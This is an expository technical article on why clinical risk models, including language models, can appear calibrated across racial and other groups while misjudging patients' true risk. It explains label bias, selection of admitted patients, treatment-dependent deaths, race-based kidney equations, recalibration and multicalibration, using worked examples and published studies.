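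Suppose that Black patients report an average pain of 7.0 and the model rates it at 6.4, while white patients report 6.7 and the model rates it at 6.6. $D$ is then 0.6 for Black patients and 0.1 for white patients. Suppose also that changing "Black" to "white" lowers the model's average rating for the Black patients from 6.4 to 6.3. An experiment that only edited race would show a tiny difference in favour of Black patients, like the one Young and Matthews found. It would not show that the model underestimates Black patients' pain by half a point more than white patients'.

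This study would need fewer patients than a comparable study of deaths, because every patient contributes a score. If the gap between a patient's score and the model's rating has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, about 770 patients in each of two groups would be enough to estimate the difference in $D$ to within 0.25 points. A group of 150 patients, though too small for a useful check of predicted deaths, would be enough to estimate that group's $D$ to within 0.4 points.

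Researchers would have to check how staff obtained each score. *Pain Assessment Disparities by Race, Ethnicity, and Language in Adult Hospitalized Patients* lists scales on which patients choose a number, a word or a drawing of a face, and scales on which a clinician scores grimacing, restlessness and muscle tension. Only the first kind records the patient's own report. It would also be useful to compare the model with physicians, although a model could do better than they do and still be imperfect. In *Pain Assessment in the Emergency Department*, a study that used video recordings, physicians' ratings agreed moderately with patients' scores and tended to be lower for younger patients.

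Systems that estimate pain from facial video need the same check. *Automated Assessment of Pain* warns that developers have tested them on a limited set of databases and calls for data that adequately represent race, sex, age and culture. Observers' biases can also affect the labels used as the standard. In *Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs*, Chinese observers rated the pain of East Asian faces lower than that of other faces, even after the researchers controlled for how much pain the faces expressed. A system trained on those labels could match them perfectly and still underestimate East Asian patients' pain.

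## What recorded outcomes leave out

If a hospital's records miss more of one group's outcomes than another's, a model's estimates can match the records in both groups and still be wrong about what happened to the patients. This is called label bias, and collecting data from more patients doesn't reduce it.

In the simplest case, the record contains a share $s_g$ of the outcomes that really occurred in group $g$, and no false ones. A model that matches the record then predicts only $s_g$ times the true number of outcomes, so its real ratio of observed to expected outcomes is

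$$\text{O/E}_g = \frac{1}{s_g}$$

If the record contains 90% of the outcomes in group A and 70% in group B, a model that looks perfectly calibrated in both has a true O/E of 1.11 in A and 1.43 in B.

### Health costs in place of illness

American hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores from one such algorithm, which didn't use race, with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its care program.

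| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The developers had trained the algorithm to predict costs, and a given score corresponded to nearly the same costs for Black and white patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. All of these patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust or discrimination in the clinic.

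The number of chronic conditions also comes from the record, and people who see doctors less often may have fewer diagnoses. Blood tests and blood pressure readings are less affected by this problem, and they also showed that Black patients were sicker at a given score.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way but on different outcomes. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

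| Outcome used for training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the outcome nearly doubled the share of Black patients but had a much smaller effect on how well the models found expensive or sick patients. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

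Readmission, length of stay and transfer to intensive care, all used as outcomes in the language-model studies, depend on access to care and staff decisions as well as illness. If patients in one group have trouble getting back to the hospital, a model that accurately predicts their readmissions could underestimate how often they become seriously ill again.

### An arthritis grade that misses some of the pain

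The same problem can affect the severity measure an analyst uses to compare groups. Radiologists commonly grade knee arthritis on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British patients. In a study of 4,172 Americans who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a standard questionnaire. Among patients with the same X-ray grade, the gap was still 9.7 points. The grade accounted for only 9% of the difference, so most of the extra pain seemed to have causes outside the knee, such as stress.

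The researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from the X-rays and tested it on 1,295 other patients. Adjusting for the network's prediction instead of the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the X-rays accounted for 43% of the unadjusted gap (95% interval 33% to 56%). Some of the pain that seemed to come from outside the knee evidently had signs on the X-rays that the standard grade missed.

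The network also predicted pain better than the standard grade did within racial groups, which suggests that it was not just recognizing Black patients from their X-rays and assigning them more pain. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the standard grade did, while networks trained on equally large, racially mixed samples accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much.

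The network still explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the standard grade, and the researchers couldn't identify which features of the knee it used. More than half of the racial gap in pain remained unexplained, and this part may well have causes outside the knee.

A model trained to reproduce radiologists' grades could match them in every group and still miss some of what causes Black patients' pain. Comparing patients with the same grade would also mislead an auditor. If a language model correctly rated the Black patients' pain higher than the white patients', the difference would look like bias until the auditor compared the ratings with the patients' own pain scores.

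The choice of measure can affect treatment. In a simulation, the researchers found that 11% of Black patients' knees qualified for knee replacement when the criteria were severe pain and a severe X-ray grade, and 22% qualified when the network's severity measure replaced the X-ray grade. They had no data on whether those patients would have benefited from surgery.

### Patients whose outcomes nobody sees

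Most of the hospital studies count deaths only among patients whom doctors admitted. Suppose that in two patient groups, A and B, half of the emergency patients with certain vital signs look ill and have a 20% risk of death, while the other half look well and have a 4% risk. The true risk for these vital signs is then 12% in both groups, and the records don't include how patients looked. The hospital admits all of these patients in group A but only the ill-looking ones in group B.

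If admission itself doesn't change the outcome, the recorded death rate is 12% in A and 20% in B. A model that uses group membership and fits these records perfectly will predict 12% and 20%. Its O/E is 1.00 among admitted patients in both groups, but it is 0.6 among all B patients who arrive with these vital signs.

Pfohl and colleagues show that the best predictor stays calibrated for the whole population if admission depends only on information the model also has, such as vital signs and group membership. In the example, the predictor is miscalibrated because the patient's appearance affects admission and predicts death but is missing from the record. They warn that an analyst can't detect such an error from the observed data without knowing how the selection works.

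Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring*, tried to estimate the selection itself. They used 425,087 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV. About half of these patients went home from the emergency department, so the data don't show whether they died. The model has three parts:

1. It estimates each patient's average risk of death from vital signs, pain score and main complaint, and adds age once the patient is in hospital.
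2. It assumes that the doctor's own estimate varies around this average, because the doctor can see signs that the record omits, such as slurred speech.
3. It assumes that the doctor admits the patient if this estimate exceeds one threshold, and chooses intensive care if it exceeds a higher one.

The researchers fitted the thresholds to admissions and deaths together. If doctors admit few members of a group and many of those admitted die, the estimated threshold tends to be high, because this pattern suggests that doctors admitted only the sickest.

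| Group | Estimated risk threshold for intensive care (95% interval) | Share admitted to intensive care | Deaths in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6.4% (5.5% to 7.3%) | 5.4% | 14.6% |
| White | 4.7% (4.5% to 4.9%) | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Black | 3.9% (3.6% to 4.2%) | 4.3% | 9.7% |
| Hispanic | 3.7% (3.1% to 4.3%) | 3.7% | 8.4% |

The thresholds were 5.1% for women and 4.5% for men. If these estimates are right, an Asian patient with a 5% risk of death would usually not go to intensive care, while a Black patient with the same risk usually would. A model that predicts transfers to intensive care could then be calibrated for both groups and still give the Asian patient a lower chance of "deterioration" than the Black patient, even though their risk of death is the same.

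The result depends on strong assumptions. The model treats doctors' risk estimates as correct, so if doctors underestimate risk in one group, that group's estimated threshold will be higher. It also assumes that doctors decide only by the risk of death. Some patients need close monitoring for conditions that rarely kill, and a group with many such patients would appear to have a low threshold. The model also gives each group a single threshold for all the years of data, however full the hospital was. Sadhuka and colleagues mention crowding, insurance and other illnesses as possible explanations for the difference between women and men, and they caution against concluding that doctors are biased.

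The model did much better than simpler methods in simulations, where the researchers had generated the data according to the model's own assumptions. Among real patients, they could check predicted deaths only for those the hospital had admitted. The estimates for patients who went home, which are the main reason for using such a model, remain untested.

### Deaths that depend on treatment

Whether a patient dies depends on their care as well as their illness. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 equally sick patients on life support. After five days, 600 in each group have recovered and 400 still need support. Half of those 400 would survive if treatment continued. In group B, doctors and families stop treatment for 100 of the 400 on day five, without choosing the sickest.

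| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment continues after day five | 400, of whom 200 die | 300, of whom 150 die |
| Treatment stops on day five | 0 | 100, all of whom die |
| Recorded death rate, all patients | 20% | 25% |
| Recorded death rate, patients on support at day five | 50% | 62.5% |

If $r$ is the risk of death with continued treatment and $w$ is the share of patients whose treatment stops, the recorded risk is

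$$r + w(1-r)$$

which gives 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 62.5% for B. A model trained on these records would be calibrated in both groups, but its higher predictions for B would reflect the earlier end of treatment.

The predictions could then make the difference larger. Suppose doctors start to discuss ending treatment when the predicted risk is above 60%. They would have this conversation about every B patient on support at day five and none of the A patients. If treatment then stopped for 200 B patients instead of 100, the recorded death rate at day five would rise to 75%, and a retrained model would predict 75%. Paulus and Kent (2020) argue in *Predictably unequal* that data from hospitals with less aggressive or poorer care could create this kind of loop by raising the predicted mortality of the kinds of patients treated there, and so encouraging doctors to withdraw care earlier. They don't estimate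 how often this happens.

Treatment can also make a dangerous illness look mild. Suppose an illness kills 40% of patients on an ordinary ward and 20% in intensive care. If every patient in group A and half of those in group B go to intensive care, the recorded death rates are 20% for A and 30% for B. If a hospital concluded from the 20% rate that group A didn't need intensive care and moved those patients to an ordinary ward, their death rate would double to 40%.

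Stopping treatment earlier isn't always worse care, because some patients don't want to stay on life support. To compare how sick the groups are, an analyst would need to know when and why treatment stopped. The analyst could treat the end of life support as censoring and use the Kaplan–Meier estimate. For the patients in the example who are still on support at day five, this correctly gives a 50% risk of death in both groups, but only because the decision to stop treatment didn't depend on a patient's chances of survival. In practice, doctors are more likely to stop treatment for the sickest patients, so the method would underestimate the risk.

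### Deaths after discharge and missing race

A hospital that counts only deaths before discharge will miss more deaths in a group whose members more often go home or to a hospice to die. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die within 30 days in each of two groups, but 90 of the deaths in group A and 70 in group B happen in the hospital. A model that correctly gives everyone a 10% risk of dying within 30 days would have an O/E of 0.90 in A and 0.70 in B against the hospital's records. An auditor would conclude that the model exaggerates the risk in B. Counting all deaths within a fixed period, as Zhou and colleagues did over one year, avoids this problem if follow-up is equally complete in both groups.

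Missing information about race can hide a real error. Suppose a model predicts 100 deaths among 1,000 Black patients and 120 die, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) is 1.2. Staff never recorded the race of 100 of these patients, who arrived unconscious. The model predicted 25 deaths among them, and 45 died. Among the other 900, it predicted 75 deaths and 75 died, so an audit that drops patients of unknown race gives an O/E of 1.

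Such an error could be hidden in the SOFA-2 audit, which counted 349 deaths among Black patients and 1,293 among patients of unknown race. If a tenth of the deaths in the unknown group were among Black patients, the audit's figures for Black patients would leave out 129 deaths, or 27% of all deaths among Black patients. The estimates could also have been better calibrated for the missing patients than for the rest, so the direction of the error is unknown.

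Errors in recorded group membership tend to make groups look more alike. If the true O/E is 1.0 in A and 1.3 in B, and patients from A account for 20% of the expected deaths recorded under B, the O/E recorded for B is 0.8 × 1.3 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 1.24. Broad or vague categories also make groups harder to compare. Sadhuka and colleagues excluded Native American patients because there were too few, and patients recorded as "Other" because the label was too unspecific. The Stanford auditors also had difficulty interpreting their results for patients recorded as "Other".

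### Base rates that come from unequal care

Suppose complete records show that 10% of patients in group A and 15% in group B die within a year of an operation. Suppose also that the whole difference comes from poorer follow-up care in group B. A model that predicts 10% for group A and 15% for group B is calibrated, but people disagree about whether a hospital should use it.

A patient deciding whether to have the operation has good reason to want the accurate number. Giving everyone the average of 12.5% would be wrong for both groups and would hide the difference in care from the people who could address it. Paulus and Kent argue that including race improves decisions for every group when doctor and patient both want the best decision for that patient and race carries information that the other variables lack.

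The opposing argument is that the estimate treats poor follow-up as if it were a fact about the patient. A patient in B who gets good follow-up has a 10% risk, and a model that used the actual quality of care would predict this. If the hospital gives scarce treatment to the patients most likely to survive, people in B lose out again because of the care they didn't get. *Predictably unequal* traces part of the disagreement to two aims in anti-discrimination law: stopping decision-makers from treating individuals differently because of their group, and reducing inequality between groups. A calibrated model may do nothing for the second aim.

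### Race in kidney-function equations

Doctors have already had this dispute about kidney function, which they usually estimate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The two most widely used equations gave Black patients a higher estimate than others with the same creatinine level. *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* explains that researchers had observed different creatinine levels and attributed them to muscle mass, which they presumed differs by race.

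The estimate affects access to transplants. In the United States, patients can start to collect waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 (*Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*). If the race adjustment raises the estimate by 16%, a Black patient who would otherwise be at 18 gets 20.9 and can't start collecting time yet. In 2022 the national transplant network required race-neutral equations for new registrations. Transplant centers also had to restore lost waiting time to Black patients already on the list.

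Of the 274 eligible patients in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 109 gained waiting time. They gained 2.7 years on average, although half gained 1.7 years or less. Another 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, so missing data also limited the correction. The study measured waiting time rather than survival, and moving some patients up a list moves others down. At the hospital group Mass General Brigham, the race-neutral calculation reclassified one in three Black patients, according to *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*.

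Removing race from the equation can also have drawbacks. *Development and validation of a race-agnostic computable phenotype for kidney health* warns that patients whose kidney disease now looks more advanced may no longer qualify as living donors and may lose access to some scans, because the drugs used for imaging can be unsafe for them. Losing donors could matter because Black patients already have lower odds of a living-donor transplant than white patients (odds ratio 0.40 in *Sociodemographic Disparities in Adults with Kidney Failure*). The equation can't be the only cause of that gap, so changing it won't close the gap alone.

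The creatinine difference is at least partly real. *A Primer in Precision Nephrology* describes research that found a correlation between creatinine and African ancestry and proposed using genetic ancestry instead of race. Leaving race out of kidney disease forecasts may even hurt Black patients. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* reports that a model trained on all patients underestimated Black patients' risk, while separate models for Black and white patients were well calibrated.

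Kidney function is an imperfect precedent for survival estimates, because doctors can measure it directly and check the equation. They can't check a single patient's forecast of death this way. The old equations may also affect audits of language models. Sadhuka and colleagues used emergency data from 2008 to 2019, before the change, so kidney estimates in MIMIC-IV records from those years may make Black patients look healthier than a race-neutral equation would.

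Doctors use a calculator that estimates a young child's risk of urinary infection to decide whether to take urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) compared the original calculator with a version that replaced race with the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever. With the new version, the share of infections detected was more similar for Black children and other children. It added a catheter recommendation for 27 Black children and removed it for 7.

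Yet the estimated benefit to patients hardly changed, averaging 0.950 with both versions. Anderson and colleagues conclude that making predictions fairer may not make outcomes fairer. They calculated the benefit from treatment costs and assumed probabilities instead of following the children, which limits this evidence. Their figures for the gap between groups are also hard to reconcile. The gap fell from 0.0151 to 0.0068, about three times the change's reported standard deviation, but their p-value of 0.44 would normally mean a change smaller than one standard deviation.

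### Informing a patient and ranking patients

Paulus and Kent call a prediction "polar" when one end of the scale is always better for the patient, as when a hospital uses it to ration organs or intensive-care beds. An estimate that helps a patient choose a treatment is non-polar, because an error in either direction can lead to a bad choice. Estimates of kidney function are used in both ways. A patient who needs a transplant benefits from a low estimate and a would-be donor needs a high one, but an accurate estimate is best for a patient who needs a scan.

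Suppose a hospital has ten intensive-care beds for ten patients from group A and ten from group B, all of whom will die without one. With a bed, 60% of group A and 50% of group B survive, and the difference comes entirely from poorer care after group B patients leave the hospital. Ranking patients by accurate survival predictions gives every bed to group A and saves six people on average. A lottery gives each group five beds on average and saves 5.5 people. If the hospital made later care for group B as good as group A's, the lottery would also save six.

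The effect reverses when a hospital gives help, such as extra follow-up visits, to the patients at highest risk. An accurate model would then rank group B patients first, and a model that left out the difference between the groups would cause them to lose visits. A patient in group B who asks about the chance of surviving with a bed should hear that it is 50%, why it is lower for group B, and whether better care afterwards is available. The hospital would still need a separate rule on whether staff may use that number when beds run short.

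## Correcting estimates that are wrong for one group

A hospital that finds a model's estimates too high or too low for one group can often correct them without changing the model. The usual method is recalibration, which uses past outcomes to adjust each estimate. It can't correct for outcomes missing from the hospital's records.

### One curve for everyone or one for each group

A common version, Platt scaling, fits a logistic curve from predicted to observed risk:

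1. The analyst takes patients with known outcomes whose records the model didn't see in training.
2. The analyst converts each predicted risk $p$ to log-odds.
3. A logistic regression of the outcomes on those log-odds gives an intercept $a$ and a slope $b$.
4. For each new patient, the hospital replaces $p$ with the corrected risk $q$:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The equation used to estimate the calibration slope can also adjust the predictions. Its intercept moves all of them up or down, and its slope spreads them out or draws them together.

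Suppose a model gives each of 1,500 patients a risk of either 30% or 60%:

| Prediction | Deaths in group A | Deaths in group B | Deaths in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 64 of 800 (8%) | 36 of 200 (18%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| 60% | 108 of 400 (27%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |

The model predicts 600 deaths, but 250 patients die. Correcting every estimate with a single curve, with $a = -1.28$ and $b = 1.08$, turns 30% into 10% and 60% into 30%, so the predicted deaths add up to 250. But the corrected model predicts 200 deaths in A, where 172 patients die (O/E of 0.86), and 50 in B, where 78 die (O/E of 1.56). O/E in B was 0.65 before the correction, so the shared curve has turned an overestimate for B into an underestimate. A ward that monitors patients above 15% would now leave out 200 B patients whose corrected estimate is 10% but whose real risk is 18%.

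Fitting the curve separately in each group gives $a = -1.46$ and $b = 1.16$ for A, and $a = -0.71$ and $b = 0.95$ for B. All four risks are then correct. AUROC within each group doesn't change. The Brier score for all patients improves only from 0.130 to 0.128, so an analyst who looked at overall accuracy would see little reason to fit separate curves.

Separate curves are less reliable in small groups. With 22 deaths among about 150 patients, the standard error of the intercept is at least 0.23, so chance alone could multiply or divide the group's corrected odds by about 1.6. A statistician can reduce this risk by moving the group's intercept $a_g$ only part of the way from the shared intercept $a$:

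$$a_g' = a + w\,(a_g - a), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the typical size of real differences between groups. If $\tau$ is 0.2, a group with 22 deaths gets 43% of the correction estimated from its own data, and a group with 349 deaths and the same death rate gets 92%. Applying only part of the correction makes large mistakes less likely, but if the small group's error is real, more than half of it remains.

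### A correction that doesn't travel

Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, show that recalibration can work well at one hospital but lose much of its benefit elsewhere. They use an event-graph model rather than a language model. It represents each intensive-care stay as a network linking the patient to timed vital signs and laboratory results, and it predicts in-hospital death for patients still in intensive care after 48 hours.

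The raw predictions were far too high because the researchers trained the model on roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivors, although only about 13% of the training patients died. This multiplies the estimated odds of death by about 6.6, so a patient with a true risk of 10% would get an estimate of about 42%.

A Platt curve fitted to 3,037 other MIMIC-IV patients, of whom 399 died, reduced ECE from 0.17–0.19 to 0.010–0.015 on three MIMIC-IV test sets, two of them from later years. The calibration slope was between 0.90 and 0.98.

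The researchers then applied the model and the same curve to 54,696 stays at 205 other American hospitals. The correction still lowered the Brier score substantially, from 0.174 to 0.088. The predictions were nearly right on average, with a calibration intercept of −0.08, but the slope was only 0.72. If the calibration curve crosses the diagonal near the death rate of 12%, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to an actual risk of about 36%, and a predicted 2% to about 3%. Gradient-boosted trees had a better slope, 0.84, but their intercept was −0.40, so the actual odds of death were about a third lower than predicted.

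Differences in record-keeping may explain part of the loss. Staff had recorded the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, for 99% of the MIMIC-IV patients but 65% of patients at the other hospitals. The model's AUROC there was 0.852 for patients with this measurement and 0.775 for those without it. If one group more often goes to hospitals that record less, the model's estimates for that group could be worse even though it doesn't use race. Uddin and colleagues report calibration only for all patients together, so their results can't show whether this happened.

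Group-specific curves can also fail at a new hospital. If patients there with a prediction of 30% have a 10% risk in both groups, the curves from the first hospital would give 8% to A and 18% to B, for an O/E of 1.25 in A and 0.56 in B. The shared curve would be right for both. The new hospital therefore needs to fit its own curves, but it may not have enough deaths. Of the 205 hospitals, 90 had fewer than 100 stays or fewer than 10 deaths, too few even to estimate AUROC for all patients combined.

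### Multicalibration

With separate curves for women, men, Black patients and white patients, it is unclear which curve to use for a Black woman. The curves can also miss errors entirely. Suppose a model gives a 20% risk to everyone in four equal-sized groups, but the true risk is 30% for Black women and white men and 10% for Black men and white women. The estimate is right on average for each race and each sex, but it is 10 percentage points off for every patient.

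Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration to deal with overlapping groups. The analyst chooses a collection of groups $\mathcal{C}$ and a tolerance $\alpha$. Write $x_i$ for the prediction and $p_i^*$ for the true risk. For every group $S$ in the collection and every predicted value $v$, the model must satisfy

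$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[p_i^* \mid i \in S,\; x_i = v\big] - v\,\Big| \le \alpha$$

with an allowance for a fraction $\alpha$ of each group, because some values will have too few patients to check. The groups don't have to be demographic. They can be any that a simple rule picks out from the record, such as patients over 80 with low blood pressure.

The algorithm starts with an existing model's predictions, or with 50% for everyone, and repeats three steps:

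1. Sort the patients in each group into bands by their current predictions, and skip any band with too few patients.
2. Compare the average prediction in each band with the observed frequency.
3. If they differ by more than the tolerance, shift all the predictions in that band by the difference.

The procedure stops when no band in any group needs a shift. To use the result on new patients, the analyst has to save the shifts and apply them in the same order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes.

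The table shows the algorithm's steps for four sets of patients of equal size, whose estimates all start at 20%. The only groups in the collection are men, women, group A and group B.

| | True risk | Start | After checking by sex | After checking by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in A | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Women in A | 20% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Men in B | 20% | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| Women in B | 30% | 20% | 25% | 30% |

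The second check can handle men and women in B separately because the first check put them in different bands. All four estimates end up correct without any combined groups in the collection. In the previous example, where the errors cancel out within each race and each sex, the algorithm would correct nothing unless the analyst added groups such as Black women.

The process must end, because shifting $n$ predictions by their average error $\delta$ reduces the total squared distance from the true risks by $n\delta^2$. For $N$ patients, this total is always between $0$ and $N$. If every shift is larger than $\alpha$ and applies to at least a fraction $\beta$ of the patients, there can be at most $1/(\beta\alpha^2)$ shifts.

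Each shift also improves accuracy if the observed frequencies are close to the true risks. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration with tolerance $\alpha$ raises the mean squared error by less than $6\alpha$ compared with the best available model, and conclude that it barely reduces accuracy. But with a tolerance of one percentage point, the error could still rise by up to 0.06. The event-graph model's recalibrated Brier score on MIMIC-IV was between 0.073 and 0.085, so an increase of 0.06 would be very large. The theorem alone therefore doesn't establish whether a hospital would lose accuracy.

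### The cost of small groups

With real data, an observed frequency may differ from the prediction by chance, and the algorithm may then correct an error that doesn't exist. In the analysis by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the number of patients with known outcomes needed to avoid this grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}$$

where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of groups and $\gamma$ is the share of patients in the smallest one. Going from 10 groups to 1,000 only triples the requirement. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. These are upper bounds for the worst case, so real data may need far fewer patients.

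Adding traits increases the amount of data needed, mainly because the combined groups are small. Six racial groups, two sexes and four age ranges make 48 combinations, and dividing each into ten bands of predictions makes 480 cells. The test of Qwen3-32B's predictions of intensive-care death included 1,965 deaths, an average of about four per cell.

Setting aside patients for the corrections also leaves fewer for training the model. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments by Hansen and colleagues that compared splitting the data and running a multicalibration algorithm with ordinary calibration methods such as isotonic regression, which fits a rising step-shaped curve. On some benchmark tasks, the ordinary methods left smaller errors across groups.

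Measures weighted by group size can hide errors that remain in small groups after correction, so *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also reports the ECE of the worst group. But when there are many small groups, the worst one will look badly calibrated by chance.

Multicalibration is already used outside medicine. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that is part of hundreds of models at Meta and doesn't require anyone to specify protected groups. Meta has far more data than a hospital, so its use there is little evidence that the method would work for rare deaths in small patient groups.

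### Race and sex together in two emergency departments

Researchers tested multicalibration on emergency visits to two Boston hospitals, with 160,016 visits from the emergency part of MIMIC-IV and 22,222 from a children's hospital. The models predicted whether the patient would be admitted. One version corrected the estimates by race or ethnicity and by sex separately, and another did so for each combination, such as Hispanic women. The table shows how much each version reduced the calibration error in these combined groups.

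| | Traits corrected separately | Combinations corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 10.6% | 21.2% |
| Children's hospital | 22.7% | 27.2% |

AUROC stayed at 0.85 in MIMIC-IV and changed by at most 0.01 at the children's hospital. Correcting combinations was clearly more effective for the adults, but these are relative reductions. If a group's ECE was 0.050, a 21.2% reduction would leave it at 0.039. (The researchers' discussion section gives 27% for MIMIC-IV instead of 21.2%.)

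American Indian and Alaska Native men were the smallest group, with about 176 of the MIMIC-IV visits (0.11%), so their result is very uncertain. If doctors admit one group too rarely, a corrected model will reproduce that error more closely.

### Changing how the model learns

Engineers can also try to make a model fairer during training. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods for predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV, using an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. The test set had 4,400 stays and 494 deaths.

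Reweighting, which gives some training patients more influence than others, nearly eliminated false alarms in every group but also caught far fewer deaths. Across ethnic groups, the median share of deaths it flagged was roughly 15% to 45%, compared with 70% to 96% for the other methods. Its AUROC was still good, so its predictions had probably shifted down relative to the fixed 50% cut-off, and a lower cut-off might have caught many of the deaths it missed.

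The researchers' own method was to retrain only the last part of the model on an equal number of patients from each of 30 combinations of ethnicity, sex and insurance. The false-positive rate fell from about 31% to 23% for patients with Medicare and from 23% to 18% for those with Medicaid, while the model still identified about 80% or more of deaths. Because the numbers had to be equal, the smallest combination limited how many patients could come from each of the others. If that combination made up the same share of the training data as of the test data (9 of 4,400), the balanced sample contained about 1,100 of the 17,883 training stays.

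Balancing the number of patients from each group evidently didn't correct the risk estimates in Al Noman and colleagues' study, because the retrained model still overestimated risk for white patients. The study reports error rates rather than calibration by group, but we can work out a limit on O/E from its figures. The model flagged about 782 white patients at a cut-off of 50%, so their predicted deaths add up to at least 391. Only 304 of them died, so O/E was at most 0.78.

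Results for combined groups were again uncertain. The model predicted 94% of deaths among Black women with Medicare and 40% among Black women in the "Other" insurance category, but the second figure is based on only five deaths.

A fairness constraint makes the goal part of the training itself. To encourage equal error rates, engineers can add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L_{\text{fair}} = L + \lambda\big(|\text{FNR}_A - \text{FNR}_B| + |\text{FPR}_A - \text{FPR}_B|\big)$$

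The accurate model in the earlier ward example would incur a penalty of about 0.56$\lambda$, because its error rates differ by 30 and 26 points. With a large enough $\lambda$, training would move it away from the correct risks.

*Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem* describes an experiment in which a penalty of this kind narrowed the gaps between racial groups in some language models, especially where the gaps had been severe. In others, the penalty reduced overall performance or made the results unstable, and differences remained between combinations of race, sex and age. The article gives no figures. The models' task seems to have been identifying patients' race from their notes, so the result may not apply to prognosis.

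Other penalties are meant to improve calibration. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on MIMIC-IV notes with two such penalties. One applies to confident mistakes, and the other pulls each patient's predicted risk toward the outcome frequency among patients with similar notes. With BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical text, the Brier score fell from 0.064 to 0.038 for death within 30 days of discharge, and from 0.032 to 0.015 for death within 7 days.

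These improvements are large, but the outcomes are rare. Only 2.87% of patients died within 30 days and 0.88% within 7 days, so giving everyone the average risk would have scored about 0.028 and 0.009, better than the new method. The training gave extra weight to the rarer outcome, which tends to make the estimates too high. A shared Platt curve would probably have removed much of that error. The similar patients in the second term can also come from other demographic groups. For a patient from a small group, most of these similar patients may come from larger groups, and the term could then pull the estimate toward the wrong frequency.

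### Using group membership or withholding it

To correct estimates by group, a hospital must use group membership, which many hospitals would rather leave out. In the example with two curves, a hospital that leaves it out gives a corrected estimate of 10% to every patient whose original prediction was 30%, although 8% of those patients in group A and 18% in group B die. Whether the correction should reflect the difference between groups when it comes from unequal care is a separate question.

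Including race can also make a model look worse. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, a model for MIMIC-IV emergency visits identified a smaller share of admissions among Black and Hispanic patients when it included race. The researchers warn that such a model may underestimate these patients' need for admission. But if doctors admitted Black patients less often than white patients with the same record, an accurate model would also miss more of their admissions.

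A model may still be able to infer patients' race when it is withheld. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that neural networks can identify patients' self-reported race from medical images, even after researchers have altered the images to hide obvious clues.

The main objection to group-specific curves is that two patients with identical records get different risks because one belongs to A and the other to B. This is hardest to defend when the group is a rough stand-in for something else. Suppose that half of the B patients with an original prediction of 30% live far from the hospital and have a 28% risk, while the other half have an 8% risk, the same as patients in A. The curve for B gives them all 18%, which matches their average risk but is off by 10 points for every patient. Recording the distance would correct the estimates without using the group.

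The designers of the urinary infection calculator for children took this approach when they replaced race with two clinical predictors. Black children gained catheter recommendations overall, but among other children, Anderson and colleagues found that 35 recommendations were removed and 8 were added. Because the designers added the two predictors when they removed race, the comparison can't show the effect of removing race alone. An intermediate version had kept race but alerted the doctor whenever race determined the recommendation, which at least let the doctor judge whether it should.

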